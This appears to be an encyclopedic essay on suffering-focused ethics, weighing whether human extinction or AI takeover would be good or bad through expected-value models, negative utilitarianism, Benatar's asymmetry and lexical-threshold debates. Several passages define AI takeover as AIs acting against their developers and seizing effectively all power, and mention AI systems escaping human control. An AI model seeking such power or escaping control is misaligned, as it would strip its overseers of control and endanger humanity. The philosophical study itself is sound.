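# Suffering-focused ethics and whether human extinction or AI takeover would be good or bad

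## The question and the sum behind it

Human extinction is the death of all humans, leaving no descendants. Philosophers have argued since at least the 1970s about how bad it would be and why. The deaths themselves are only part of the answer, because billions of people now alive will die whether or not humanity goes extinct, many of them horribly and before their time. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, argues that the difference is that others ordinarily live on after them.

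The most common explanation of why that matters appeals to the number of good lives the future could contain. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of the online textbook utilitarianism.net, argues that if humanity survives, civilisation may flourish for billions of years and an enormous number of people may lead fulfilling lives, all of which extinction would prevent.

The argument assumes that the future will be good on balance, a premise its proponents often leave unstated. Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, calls this premise future-optimism. If the future will instead be bad on balance, the same vast numbers that made extinction look terrible count against survival. Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies whose interests people take into account, also holds that the case for putting extinction risk first depends on survival having a highly positive value.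 Derek Parfit, whose work shaped much of this debate, leaned towards optimism, but he wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good, and Mogensen remarks that "might" falls far short of "will".

*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) records both empirical and ethical doubts about the premise. Some people think humans do so much harm to other species that early extinction would be a net gain even if happiness and suffering count equally. Others hold a form of suffering-focused ethics, a family of views that give reducing suffering varying degrees of priority over creating happiness. The stronger that priority, the better the future would have to be for its loss to be bad.

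### Which disaster

Other animals could survive human extinction. An engineered pandemic could kill every human but would probably spare distantly related animals, since genetic distance hinders pathogens from crossing between species. Arguments about the end of all sentient life, meaning every creature that can feel, do not carry over to human extinction. Negative utilitarianism holds that one outcome is worse than another if it contains more suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that this view would justify painlessly killing all humans. Mogensen answers that this doesn't follow, because animals would remain and their suffering counts too.

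The words "with no descendants" also matter. Mogensen imagines a future with no human bodies but billions of minds running on computers, copied long ago from scanned human brains and still much like ours. That outcome is very different from what most people fear when they think of extinction.

Existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction, and it depends on a value judgment. Greaves uses premature human extinction as the benchmark and includes any event that is about as bad or worse. Her examples include a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never returns, and a permanent worldwide dictatorship under which most people live badly. The benchmark works only if extinction is enormously bad, and Greaves concedes that anyone who denies this will need a different one.

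AI takeover means AI systems seizing control of the future from humanity, with or without killing everyone. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses a somewhat narrower definition, in which the AIs act egregiously against their developers' intentions and end up with effectively all power, without having acquired it through trade with humans on terms that the AIs largely honour. Humans might survive this but lose power, though Redwood Research expects the future would probably be much less good. Greaves notes that even if a non-sentient AI took over and humanity died out, this need not be an existential catastrophe, because the AI might go on to create large numbers of beings with very good lives.

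An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond anything so far on Earth. In 2016, David Althaus and Lukas Gloor wrote about the risk that continued human development could itself produce such suffering. Preventing extinction can therefore increase s-risks.

Comparing survival with extinction also requires settling what survival means. Mogensen borrows a case from the philosophy of death in which a bus kills a young person who has stepped off the kerb. Her death hardly looks like a loss if we compare it with surviving the crash and dying of her injuries a few weeks later. The sensible comparison is with a life in which no crash happened. Likewise, extinction should be compared with a world without its cause, as far as one can imagine that cause away, and not with a world of a few dying survivors. Survival in this sense means getting past some date, with all the later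 risks still to come.

### The long-term future as a sum

Nobody knows which future would follow survival, so most writers on the question work with expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving a thousand people has the same expected value as saving a hundred for certain. Calculating it requires a theory of what makes an outcome good, and the usual starting point is total utilitarianism, the view that an outcome is as good as its total happiness minus its total suffering, with the two weighted equally. On this view, an additional good life adds the same value however many people there already are, which is why the size of the future matters so much.

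Sittler, whose paper has also appeared under the name Adamczewski (2017), sets the calculation out in a basic model. Divide the future into periods, say centuries. Then the expected value of the long-term future is

V = Σ P(t) × N(t) × Q(t), summed over all periods t,

where P(t) is the probability that civilisation reaches period t, N(t) is the expected number of morally relevant beings at that time, and Q(t) is the expected average value of their lives during it. The model makes visible how different the misfortunes under the heading of existential risk are. Extinction lowers P. A failure to settle space keeps N small. A permanent repressive regime lowers Q, and may push it below zero.

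The first factor is smaller than talk of billions of years suggests. If the risk of extinction is r in every century, the expected duration of civilisation is (1 − r)/r centuries. At a risk of 50 percent that is one century, and at 1 percent it is 99. Even a constant risk of one in a million per century would make surviving for a billion years, or ten million centuries, virtually impossible. Civilisation is likely to last that long only if the risk falls and stays low. Sittler describes two ways this could happen. Humanity might discover every dangerous technology and survive them all, or it might spread to settlements so far apart that no single disaster could reach them all.

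How much one gains by preventing extinction now depends heavily on this. Under constant risk, halving this century's risk adds only half a century to the expected duration, whatever r is. A lower risk means a longer future to protect but less risk to remove, and the two effects cancel, a result Sittler takes from the philosopher Toby Ord. If instead the risk were 10 percent a century for a thousand years and 0.1 percent thereafter, the expected duration would be roughly 350 centuries, and halving this century's risk would add nearly twenty centuries. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends this modelling with more elaborate patterns of risk and of growth in value.

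Settling space would also multiply N. Sittler cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies around our own, could hold 10^23 biological humans.

These huge numbers can make the outcome much better or much worse. If Q(t) is negative in the periods that matter, raising P or N makes things worse on the same scale. Q(t) therefore decides the sign of the answer, and it is the factor we know least about. Sittler finds this position unenviable because, if we cannot reliably influence how good the distant future is, we have to guess whether it will be good or bad overall and act on that guess.

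The model multiplies the expected number of beings by their expected average welfare, which is valid only if the two are independent. In the forum discussion of *The expected value of the long-term future*, a reader objected that the quality of life in large worlds should count for more than the quality in small ones. Suppose, for example, that there is an even chance of a small world of 10 beings whose lives are worth +5 each and a large one of 1,000 beings whose lives are worth −1 each. The expected number is 505 and the expected average is +2, so their product is +1,010. But the small world is worth +50 and the large one −1,000, so the true expectation is −475. Sittler acknowledges the independence assumption and thinks it probably fails in the happier direction, with technology making populations both larger and better off. Either way, it is safer to add up the total in each possible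 future before averaging over futures.

### The break-even weight

It also helps to keep happiness and suffering apart instead of folding them into one average, since people disagree about how to trade one against the other. Let H be the expected happiness that survival adds compared with extinction, and S the expected suffering that it adds. Let w be the suffering weight, the number by which one multiplies a unit of suffering before setting it against a unit of happiness. Then survival is better than extinction when

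H > w × S.

Total utilitarianism is the case w = 1. If survival adds some suffering, so that S > 0, dividing both sides by S turns the condition into w < H/S. The ratio H/S is the break-even weight, at which survival and extinction are equally good. By this sum alone, anyone whose suffering weight is below H/S should prefer survival, and anyone whose weight is above it should prefer extinction.

David Althaus uses the same comparison in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*. He calls the weight a person gives to reducing suffering relative to creating happiness the N-ratio, for normative, and the ratio of happiness to suffering they expect in the future the E-ratio. Someone who thinks reducing suffering is a hundred times as important as creating happiness, but expects a thousand times as much happiness as suffering, should still want humanity to survive.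 A person can prefer extinction because they give suffering a high weight, even if they are fairly optimistic about the future, or because they weigh the two equally and expect more suffering than happiness.

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose extinction would leave a universe with no happiness or suffering, and survival would lead to one of three futures.

| Future | Probability | Happiness | Suffering | Total at weight 1 | Total at weight 10 |
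|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 50% | 100 | 1 | 99 | −(10) + 100 = 90 |
| Mixed | 40% | 20 | 10 | 10 | −80 |
| Bad | 10% | 1 | 60 | −59 | −599 |
| Expected | | 58.1 | 10.5 | 47.6 | −46.9 |

Expected happiness is 0.5 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.1 × 1 = 58.1. Expected suffering is 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 10.5. The two balance when suffering gets 58.1/10.5, or about 5.5, times the weight of happiness. A total utilitarian, who weights them equally, gets a net value of 47.6 and wants humanity to survive. Someone who gives suffering ten times the weight of happiness gets −46.9 and considers an empty universe better.

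The bad future has only a one-in-ten chance but supplies 6 of the 10.5 units of expected suffering, so small changes in its probability move the result a good deal. If its chance were 20 percent and the flourishing future's chance fell to 40 percent, the break-even weight would drop to about 2.9. With the bad future at 5 percent and the flourishing future at 55 percent, it would rise to about 8.4. Someone can also prefer extinction on this sum while thinking that the most likely future is wonderful, because at weight 10 the flourishing future is still worth +90 but the other two outweigh it.

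If the world would still be inhabited after human extinction, H and S are the differences in happiness and suffering between that world and one where humanity survives. S can then be negative, meaning that survival reduces suffering overall. If survival also adds happiness, it is better than extinction at every positive weight.

The break-even weight depends on what counts as a unit of happiness or suffering, so it is less exact than it looks. Althaus doubts that either has objective units. If the unit of suffering is made half as large, the same future contains twice as many units of suffering, and the break-even weight falls by half. A weight of 10 therefore means little unless it is clear which suffering is being compared with which happiness. Even one person may have no single weight. Althaus imagines Anna, who would accept a minute of torture only in exchange for many years of flourishing,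 but would accept a week of depression for a single good hour.

### What the sum leaves out

No finite weight can express a lexical view, on which no amount of happiness can outweigh some kinds or amounts of suffering.

The sum also accounts oddly for the people alive today. The happiness they would have gone on to enjoy is part of H, but it is tiny compared with the happiness of the possible billions of years after them. The sum has no separate entry for the harm of dying, their unfinished plans, their wish to live or their right not to be killed. Mogensen separates the question of which outcome is better from what anyone ought to do, and leaves room for moral constraints that don't reduce to outcomes. A person could therefore accept every number in the table, and a weight of 10, and still think it monstrous to bring about extinction.

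Values other than welfare can also change the answer. Knowledge, art and justice may matter apart from how they make anyone feel, so two people who agree about everything that will happen can still disagree about whether it is good. Althaus illustrates this with an AI that cares only about having more paperclips and less spam. It could agree with a utilitarian on every detail of the future, including that there will be a thousand times as much pleasure as suffering, and still consider that future bad because it will contain ten times as many spam emails as paperclips.

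The philosopher Johann Frick has argued that humanity is valuable in itself because of its intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities, and that we have reason to preserve it, much as we do other valuable things. This would favour survival without appealing to the number of happy lives. Mogensen thinks the argument supports survival less than it seems to. If the future held so much suffering that total utilitarianism recommended extinction, that would be strong evidence that humanity is not valuable on the whole. A concern to preserve valuable things also extends naturally to other species, which humans have been wiping out over the past 500 years at rates at least as high as those of the great prehistoric mass extinctions.

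## How suffering-focused views weigh suffering against happiness

People with suffering-focused views disagree widely about how much weight to give suffering relative to happiness. Some multiply suffering by a modest number, while others leave much or all happiness out of the sum. *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Vinding, 2020) uses its title as an umbrella term for all these views, so that people who disagree about theory can work together to reduce suffering.

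Negative utilitarianism is the best-known suffering-focused view. Karl Popper wrote that suffering makes a moral appeal for help, and that there is no similar call to make a contented man happier. R. N. Smart coined the name while attacking the view. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, Ord distinguishes four versions of differing strength and rejects them all. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* responds to him and traces the underlying idea back beyond Popper to Epicurus and Buddhist ethics.

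### From a finite weight to suffering alone

Suppose that humans went extinct because people stopped having children, so nobody died early, and that no other sentient life remained. This case shows what each view implies about extinction, other things equal.

The mildest view gives suffering a finite extra weight. Enough happiness can make up for any amount of suffering, but it takes more than one unit of happiness to offset one unit of suffering. On this view, extinction is preferable only when the weight on suffering is above the break-even weight.

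The procreation asymmetry is the view that creating a miserable life is bad, while creating a happy one is not good, or is much less good. Vinding quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." In the childless scenario, survival would add only new people. If their happiness counts for nothing, a single miserable life makes the future worse than no future, however many happy lives it also contains. The asymmetry is about whole lives, though, so ordinary pains within a life well worth living don't count against creating that life. A version far more favorable to survival would hold that happy lives give no reason to create a population but can still offset miserable ones within it.

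Vinding supports the asymmetry with a case from Lukas Gloor and Adriano Mannino. A traveller can either create a million happy beings on an empty planet or give 1,000 miserable beings on another planet the means to live happily. Many people would help the 1,000. But they would probably not think it better to create a million miserable beings than to make 1,000 happy beings miserable. Potential misery seems to matter as much as actual misery, but potential happiness seems to matter less than actual happiness. Ord accepts that people have such intuitions but thinks they may be about creating lives rather than suffering as such. Someone can deny that adding a happy person is good and still weigh happiness and suffering equally among people who already exist.

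Lexical views with a threshold allow happiness to outweigh suffering up to a certain point, but not beyond it. The threshold may be based on how intense a pain is, how much suffering there is in total, or how bad a whole life is. On these views, extinction is preferable if survival would add any suffering past the threshold. It is unclear how to apply them when there is only a chance of such suffering. If any chance of extreme suffering outweighs all happiness, even a one-in-a-trillion chance is enough to make extinction preferable. If some chances are too small to count, proponents have to specify a cutoff.

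Strict negative utilitarianism counts only suffering, so a future with any suffering is worse than an empty world, and a painless paradise is exactly as good as an empty world. Ord also describes a variant in which happiness breaks ties. In that variant, a painless paradise is better than an empty world, but even slight pain would make it worse than an empty world.

Gloor's account of pleasure, which Vinding discusses, makes giving happiness no weight seem less strange. On this account, something nearly always bothers us slightly, such as thirst, boredom or a tight shoe, and we usually forget it for a while through pleasure. A perfectly contented person therefore lacks nothing that bliss could supply. Vinding cites a review by the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues, which found that people have many more techniques for escaping bad moods than for inducing good ones. But that could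 equally be because bad moods are more urgent, and pleasure might still be worth having for its own sake.

### More suffering, or suffering that counts for more

Ord calls people "practically negative utilitarians" if they weigh suffering and happiness equally but focus on suffering for factual reasons. The strong form of this position includes the belief that suffering outweighs happiness in all or most human lives. The weak form includes only the belief that relieving suffering is often the more effective way to help, which Ord finds perfectly reasonable and which implies nothing about extinction. Both beliefs are factual, so evidence could overturn them, but counting moments of joy and pain will not settle the value question of whether suffering matters more than an equal amount of happiness.

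Vinding argues that the worst suffering is far more extreme than the best happiness. Adam Smith observed that little can be added to the happiness of a healthy man with no debts and a clear conscience, though much can be taken from it. Baumeister's review found that bad events, emotions and feedback generally have more impact than good ones. Vinding then imagines an offer of ten years of the greatest bliss in exchange for some time in the worst possible suffering. Many people would refuse outright, and he thinks those who would accept a full day are among the most willing. Even they want 3,650 days of bliss for each day of agony.

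The figure comes from a thought experiment, not a survey, and hardly anyone who considers the offer has experienced either extreme. Baumeister's evidence concerns everyday psychology and serious misfortunes, so we can learn little from it about the limits of what a mind can feel. The ratio could also mean either that a day of the worst agony contains 3,650 times as much suffering as the best day contains happiness, or that the amounts are equal and the suffering matters 3,650 times as much. Using the ratio as both a quantity and a weight counts it twice and multiplies the agony by more than 13 million.

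### An hour of torture

In *Would extinction be so bad?*, Crisp (2021) imagines an asteroid about to destroy all life on Earth and a person who can deflect it. To judge whether she should, he uses C. I. Lewis's test of imagining going through all the experiences oneself. If God offered him every pain and pleasure that life on Earth would ever contain, Crisp would not be eager to accept. He then considers a simpler choice between immediate non-existence and an hour of electric-shock torture followed by a period of pleasure and other goods. He thinks it "not unreasonable" to hold that no amount of good could counterbalance the hour of torture.

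The argument has three premises. The first is that what one would choose to live through is a guide to how good an outcome is. The second is that it is right to refuse the hour however much happiness follows. The third, which nobody seriously doubts, is that the future will contain at least one such hour. Together they imply that letting the asteroid hit would have the best outcome. Crisp claims only that extinction might be good and that the question deserves much more attention.

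The refusal is the weak point. Crisp supports it with the testimony of Jacobo Timerman, who was tortured in Argentina and concluded that he could not convey the pain to anyone, and of Harriet Martineau, who found during a remission that she could no longer recall her own pain. This is good evidence that comfortable people underestimate agony, but it doesn't show by how much. Even if they underestimate it hugely, its weight could still be finite. We are probably no better at imagining a billion years of bliss. Crisp also mentions people who would choose an eternal, barely perceptible headache over a year of agony. Their choice suggests that mild pain never adds up to agony, but it compares two kinds of suffering rather than suffering with happiness.

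A related argument from self-interest involves an ideally rational hedonist, who cares only about the pleasure and pain in her own life, knows exactly what every experience is like and has no biases. She can have any amount of happiness, for any length of time, if she first endures a week of the worst possible torture. Many people would refuse. Those who would accept, or who think that she should, supposedly rely on some compelling argument that enough happiness makes up for any finite harm. If there is no such argument, we should trust the intuition that some harms are too great for any amount of happiness to make up for them.

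Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, has argued that a large enough benefit can outweigh even terrible suffering. People accept tiny risks of terrible things for modest benefits, as when they leave the house despite a minute chance of abduction and torture. If a small benefit is worth a small chance of a horror, then multiplying both sides gives a benefit large enough to be worth the horror itself. One answer is that humans are poor at reasoning about tiny probabilities, so their willingness to leave the house is weak evidence about whether any benefit could outweigh torture. A consistent ranking of outcomes also doesn't require that some finite amount of happiness can make up for every amount of suffering. Suppose that the happiness needed to make up for an amount of suffering x is x/(1 − x/10). Suffering of 5 then requires 10 units of happiness, 9 requires 90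 and 9.9 requires 990, while no amount is enough for suffering of 10.

This shows that the hedonist who refuses is not irrational, but it does less to show that she is right. Someone else may find it intuitively obvious that an eternity of bliss is worth one terrible week, and trusting that intuition would lead them to accept the trade. The hedonist's choice also concerns a single life, whereas if humanity survives, the people who suffer most and the people who are happiest will mostly be different people.

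### Happiness at someone else's expense

Vinding's case against causing suffering to create happiness relies mostly on that separation. If enough happiness always outweighs suffering, it is right to torture one person for the enjoyment of a large enough audience, which Vinding finds abhorrent. Such a spectacle is also wrong because it uses the victim as a tool, so he compares two cases that involve the same act but different purposes. In both, an onlooker can press a button that makes A torture B, and C knows nothing about A or B. In one case, the torture gives C great pleasure, and in the other it saves C from even worse torture. Vinding thinks only the rescue could be permissible, however great C's pleasure would be.

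He finds support in two principles from other philosophers. Parfit held that benefits to a person who is already well off cannot compensate for another person's burdens, except when the two people love each other. Seana Shiffrin holds that we may harm someone without their consent to spare them a greater harm, but never merely to benefit them. Vinding applies this reasoning to a future of 10^32 people, of whom 99.999999 percent are extremely happy. The other 10^24 people, far more than the Earth could hold, suffer extremely, and he asks what could justify creating them.

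The button case doesn't fully isolate suffering, because we may care more about helping people who are worse off. C may already be well off when he gains pleasure, but he would be very badly off if he didn't escape torture. Ord suggests testing this by asking whether we would rather spare a very fortunate person some minor suffering or give some happiness to a person whose life is wretched. Anyone who would rather give the happiness is moved at least partly by who is worse off. Giving priority to the worst off would still make the most miserable lives in a vast future count for more, but it wouldn't make their suffering impossible to outweigh.

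Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, raises a similar doubt about Ursula K. Le Guin's story of Omelas, a joyful city whose happiness depends on the misery of one imprisoned child. Some citizens walk away when they learn of this. Mogensen thinks readers who sympathise with them are reacting to the wrong done to the child, rather than expressing a belief that no happiness outweighs such misery, especially as walking away does nothing to help her. He no longer has the same reaction when he imagines that she lives in a distant country and her suffering does not produce the city's happiness, but any rescue would certainly destroy that happiness.

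### Benatar's asymmetry

David Benatar goes further than the procreation asymmetry and holds that coming into existence is always a harm. His argument, which Vinding quotes, compares a person existing with that person never existing.

| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Bad | Good, even though nobody enjoys its absence |
| Pleasure | Good | Not bad, because nobody is deprived |

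Benatar argues that never existing is better than existing as far as pain is concerned. He sees no advantage in existing as far as pleasure is concerned, because nobody misses the pleasure that never comes. Since every life contains some pain, he concludes that it would always have been better not to start one. Christoph Fehige reaches a similar result about desires. He thinks we do no good by creating a desire and then satisfying it, and that what matters is avoiding frustrated desires.

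In the row for pleasure, "good" looks better than "not bad", so existence appears to have an advantage. To deny this, Benatar has to hold that a missing pleasure counts against an outcome only if somebody is deprived of it, while a missing pain counts in its favour even if nobody benefits. People who already feel that we have no duty to create happy children may accept this difference. Others have little reason to, and the view also implies, implausibly, that a life that was all joy except for one pinprick would be better not started.

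Benatar's conclusion is about starting lives. He thinks ending a life needs a much stronger justification than not starting one, and that death is very bad. His argument therefore supports extinction through childlessness, not through killing.

### Mogensen's proof

Crisp and Vinding ask readers to share a judgment about extreme suffering, whereas Mogensen derives a lexical view from premises that don't involve trade-offs between torture and bliss. He examines what we would have to give up to avoid this conclusion, without claiming that we should accept it.

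Here, a "tortured life" means a life of extreme agony, and a "drab life" means one that falls just short of being worth living. The argument has two main premises.

- *Torture is worse than drabness.* Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of drab lives.
- *Bad lives can outweigh good ones.* However many good lives are added to a population, and however good they are, adding enough drab lives alongside them makes the outcome worse than adding nobody.

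The proof connects them with three structural assumptions. First, we can rank any two populations. Second, if population A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Third, adding the same people to two populations never changes how they rank against each other.

1. Suppose that one tortured life were at least as good as some number k of drab lives.
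2. Two tortured lives would then be at least as good as 2k drab lives, three at least as good as 3k, and so on for any number.
3. That contradicts the premise that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of drab ones. So even one tortured life is worse than any number of drab lives.
4. Now take any population and add any number of good lives. By the premise about bad lives, some number n of drab lives, added with them, makes the outcome worse than adding nobody.
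5. Replace the n drab lives with one tortured life. By step 3 the outcome is now worse still.
6. So adding a single tortured life is for the worse, however many good lives come with it.

Few philosophers will want to reject the second structural assumption, and Mogensen cannot take the idea of rejecting it seriously. Dropping the third would let facts about people long dead decide whether it is good to have children. Parfit objected that research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to that decision. Mogensen finds it plausible that we cannot rank every pair of populations. Dropping the assumption that we can only weakens the result, so that it takes some larger number of tortured lives to outweigh all the good ones. Ten billion would be a natural choice, given the cases philosophers use to motivate the first premise. One estimate puts the expected number of future people at 10^28, and in a population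 that size, one tortured life in every billion billion is enough to reach ten billion.

That leaves the two main premises. If we reject the first, a natural alternative is that ten billion lives of agony are better than some vast number of drab ones. Total utilitarians already accept this, but many other people find it repugnant. If we reject the second, we accept that some lives are so good that they justify creating any number of drab ones. Mogensen shows how this could work by measuring welfare with two numbers, one for what is deep and important in a life, such as autonomy or meaning, and one for more trivial goods and bads. The second number matters only when the first numbers are equal. If an excellent life scores (1, 0) and a drab one (0, −1), then one excellent life and a trillion drab ones add up to (1, −1,000,000,000,000), which still ranks above (0, 0). A tortured life might score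 (−1, 0), so two excellent lives would more than make up for it. Nebel, in *Totalism Without Repugnance*, develops a detailed theory of this kind.

This second way of avoiding the conclusion seems better for anyone who wants to hold that torture is bad and survival is valuable, though it means accepting an unlimited number of drab lives. A person can also, as Mogensen mentions, accept the conclusion but set the threshold so low that perhaps nobody will ever live a life that bad. However, a view that applies to nobody would give little guidance.

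### The sequence objection

Ord's main argument against lexical views with a threshold uses a long series of small changes.

1. Line up levels of suffering from extreme agony down to a pinprick, with each level barely distinguishable from the next.
2. A million people suffering at one level is only finitely many times as bad as a million people suffering at the level just below.
3. Multiplying these ratios along the line gives a finite number. With 1,000 steps, each a tenfold change at most, agony is at most 10^1000 times as bad as pinpricks.
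4. In the same way, a million people with a pinprick each is only finitely many times as bad as one person with a pinprick.
5. Some happiness outweighs one pinprick, as holders of a threshold view usually agree. Say that a happy year is enough.
6. By adding happiness in small steps, we can reach any multiple of the value of that year.
7. So some amount of happiness outweighs a million people in extreme agony, which the lexical view denies.

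Defenders of the view have to reject a step in the argument to avoid its conclusion. They can say that at some point a barely noticeable increase in pain, or one more pinprick, makes an unlimited difference, or that the value of happiness has an upper limit. Ord finds all of these very unintuitive, though he can imagine people accepting one of them.

Knutsson (2016) replies that a lexical view needs neither infinite badness nor a sharp threshold. Its defenders can say that some suffering is worse than any number of lesser pains without calling it "infinitely worse". They can also treat the threshold as vague, just as some men are bald and others are not, though nobody can say which lost hair makes a man bald. The Center for Reducing Suffering adds that Ord assumes we can represent all value by ordinary numbers and add it up, which lexical views deny.

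These replies weaken the objection but don't defeat it, because one can restate it without numbers. The restated version starts from the premise that, however many people suffer at one level, it would be worse for some larger number to suffer very slightly less. Repeating this comparison at lower and lower levels implies that some huge number of pinpricks is worse than one person's agony. Defenders of a threshold among pains must say that the premise fails at some level. Vagueness explains why they can't say which level, but not why the premise fails at all.

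In its discussion of the varieties of lexical view, the Center for Reducing Suffering tries to explain how a small change in an experience can make a difference that no number of experiences can make up. It observes that a slightly bad experience differs only a little from a neutral one, yet is worse than any number of neutral ones. The example works because neutral experiences have no badness to add up. Mild pains do have some, so it would take a further argument to show that a similar boundary exists between mild and extreme pain. Vinding (2020), in *Clarifying lexical thresholds*, defines the boundary by how an experience feels rather than by its physical cause, so nobody has to name the temperature at which a burn crosses it.

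A ceiling on the value of happiness avoids the problem differently. In Knutsson's illustration, all possible happiness is worth at most one million units, so it can make up for suffering of 500,000 units but never for suffering of two million. However, if the badness of mild pains adds up, two million pinpricks of one unit each would also outweigh any possible paradise, which is hardly what most people with lexical intuitions have in mind.

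Rejecting lexical views also has an awkward result, because if the steps in the sequence hold, some number of pinpricks is worse than a million people in extreme agony. Ord would attribute our resistance to this conclusion to our poor grasp of large numbers. Anyone who finds that explanation unconvincing has good reason to take a blurred threshold seriously.

### Ord's other objections

Ord objects to strict negative utilitarianism by imagining a painless utopia full of love and joy that is about to lose nearly all its happiness, leaving its people with muzak and potatoes but still no suffering. A strict negative utilitarian would be indifferent to this loss, and Ord thinks one would have to be crazy to agree. A similar objection applies to the view that happiness only breaks ties between outcomes with equal suffering, since that view would require reducing everyone to muzak and potatoes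 to prevent one scratch from a rose thorn.

The Center for Reducing Suffering answers that words such as "loss" and "threat" suggest an injury that the case is supposed to exclude. It proposes imagining instead that nothing exists yet, and that the choice is between creating a blissful world and creating one whose people are perfectly untroubled. Choosing the untroubled world then seems much less callous. The reframing helps, but most people would probably still choose the blissful world if doing so involved no sacrifice, and a strict negative utilitarian has no reason to prefer it.

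Ord argues that the finite-weight view is incoherent. The claim that suffering counts ten times as much as happiness requires a common scale on which amounts of the two can be equal before the weight is applied. If the scale measures moral importance, a unit of each matters equally by definition, so suffering gets no extra weight. Ord thinks the only workable scale is how much an experience adds to or subtracts from a person's wellbeing.

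Ord bases what he regards as his main argument on that scale. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness, which would make each of them better off. At a weight of 3, the suffering counts as 15, so the trade is wrong, even though rejecting it leaves everyone worse off. Ord sees the same conflict whenever people exercise at the gym, run for a bus to the theatre or stay hungry to see the end of a film.

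Knutsson doubts that the everyday cases involve trading suffering for happiness. Exercise prevents poor health, and leaving a film early brings frustration, so people who put up with discomfort in these cases may be avoiding other suffering. He thinks a clearer case would be someone who lets a medical company make her ill for a short time and spends the fee on champagne instead of a decent sparkling wine, and he finds it reasonable to call that a bad trade.

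He also denies that wellbeing is the only possible scale. One could measure happiness and suffering by their intensity, for example by counting just noticeable differences, and hold that a step of suffering is worse for a person than a step of happiness is good for her. The video-maker Benthamite instead proposes taking a fixed number of particles and defining one unit of happiness as that of the happiest brain they could form. Total utilitarians also need a common scale if they want to claim that happiness and suffering matter equally.

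Measuring by intensity answers the worse-for-everyone argument, because the 5 units of suffering may now lower people's wellbeing more than the 10 units of happiness raise it. But it also changes the view, because a person can include the extra weight for suffering when measuring wellbeing and then add up wellbeing as any total utilitarian would. The disagreement is then about how bad suffering is for the person who has it. The claim that suffering does more damage to wellbeing is more modest than what many negative utilitarians claim, and it looks like the easiest form of a finite weight to defend.

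Ord also objects that these views imply that many ordinary deaths, or the destruction of the world, would be an improvement. In its reply to the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, a critic of negative utilitarianism, the Center for Reducing Suffering notes that he grants that many common objections to the view have counterparts against classical utilitarianism. For example, a total utilitarian has to approve of the torture spectacle if the audience is large enough.

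### How bad the future must be

The table is again about the childless scenario, in which nobody dies early and no other sentient life remains. "Preferable" means only that the outcome is better.

| View | Suffering weight | When extinction is preferable |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism, for comparison | 1 | The future contains more suffering than happiness |
| Finite extra weight | Some number w above 1 | The future contains less than w units of happiness per unit of suffering, so less than 10 at a weight of 10 |
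| Procreation asymmetry, with happy lives counting a little | A finite extra weight on miserable lives | The miserable lives, with their extra weight, outweigh the happy ones |
| Procreation asymmetry, with happy lives counting for nothing | No finite number for miserable lives | The future contains any miserable life, unless happy lives may offset it |
| Benatar's asymmetry | No finite number for suffering in new lives | The future contains any new life with some pain in it |
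| Lexical view with a threshold | Finite below the threshold, no finite number above it | The future contains any suffering past the threshold, perhaps a single hour or a single life |
| Negative utilitarianism with happiness as a tie-breaker | No finite number | The future contains any suffering, though a painless happy future beats an empty world |
| Strict negative utilitarianism | Happiness has no weight | The future contains any suffering, and a painless happy future only equals an empty world |

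## How much happiness and suffering a surviving humanity would create

Whether extinction would be good or bad depends on how much happiness and suffering survival would bring, except on views that hold any future containing suffering to be worse than extinction. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) forecast this both by extrapolating from the lives of people and animals today and by reasoning from what powerful future agents would want and be able to do. In both cases, they add up welfare as a total utilitarian would and compare the result with an empty universe.

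### Why space settlement dominates

If humanity settled space, the future could hold so many beings that even a small chance of settlement would account for nearly all of the expected number. Suppose survivors have only a 1 percent chance of settling space, and a settled future would contain a million times as many beings as a future on Earth. If the number of beings in a future on Earth counts as 1, settlement adds 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 to the expected number, while staying on Earth adds 0.99. About 99.99 percent of the expected beings therefore live in the settled future. Brauner and Grosse-Holz don't think settlement is especially unlikely if humanity survives, so they treat "a future with humanity" as one in which humanity settles space.

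Brauner and Grosse-Holz include any settlement that starts from human civilisation, even if the settlers are AI systems that have escaped human control.

The answer could be different if everyone stayed on Earth. So far, humans have affected wild animals mainly by destroying their habitats, which reduces their numbers. Someone who thinks wild animals suffer more than they enjoy could therefore welcome human survival on Earth but worry about space settlers taking wildlife with them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think most views concerned with welfare would favour survival in the Earth-bound case, but that case contributes little to their estimate.

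### Extrapolating from today's lives

For each human alive, there are three or four farmed land animals and about 13 farmed fish. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, using estimates from Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, put the number of wild vertebrates at about 10,000 per human and the number of insects and spiders at between 100 million and 10 billion per human. They expect these ratios to fall because plant-based or lab-grown meat may become cheaper than raising animals, moral concern for animals may grow, and wild populations have been shrinking. But global meat consumption per person has been rising for over fifty years.

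Adding up the welfare of a person, a cow and a beetle requires a weight for each. The weights could be based on brain mass, the number of neurons, mental abilities or the probability that the animal is conscious, which the funder Open Philanthropy put at 80 percent for cows. The choice matters a great deal for small animals. An animal with a millionth as many neurons as a human counts as a millionth of a person if weighted by its neurons, but as a thousandth if weighted by their square root. If there are 100,000 such animals per human, and before weighting a human life is worth +1 and an animal life −1, the total per human is 1 − 0.1 = +0.9 by neuron count and 1 − 100 = −99 by square root.

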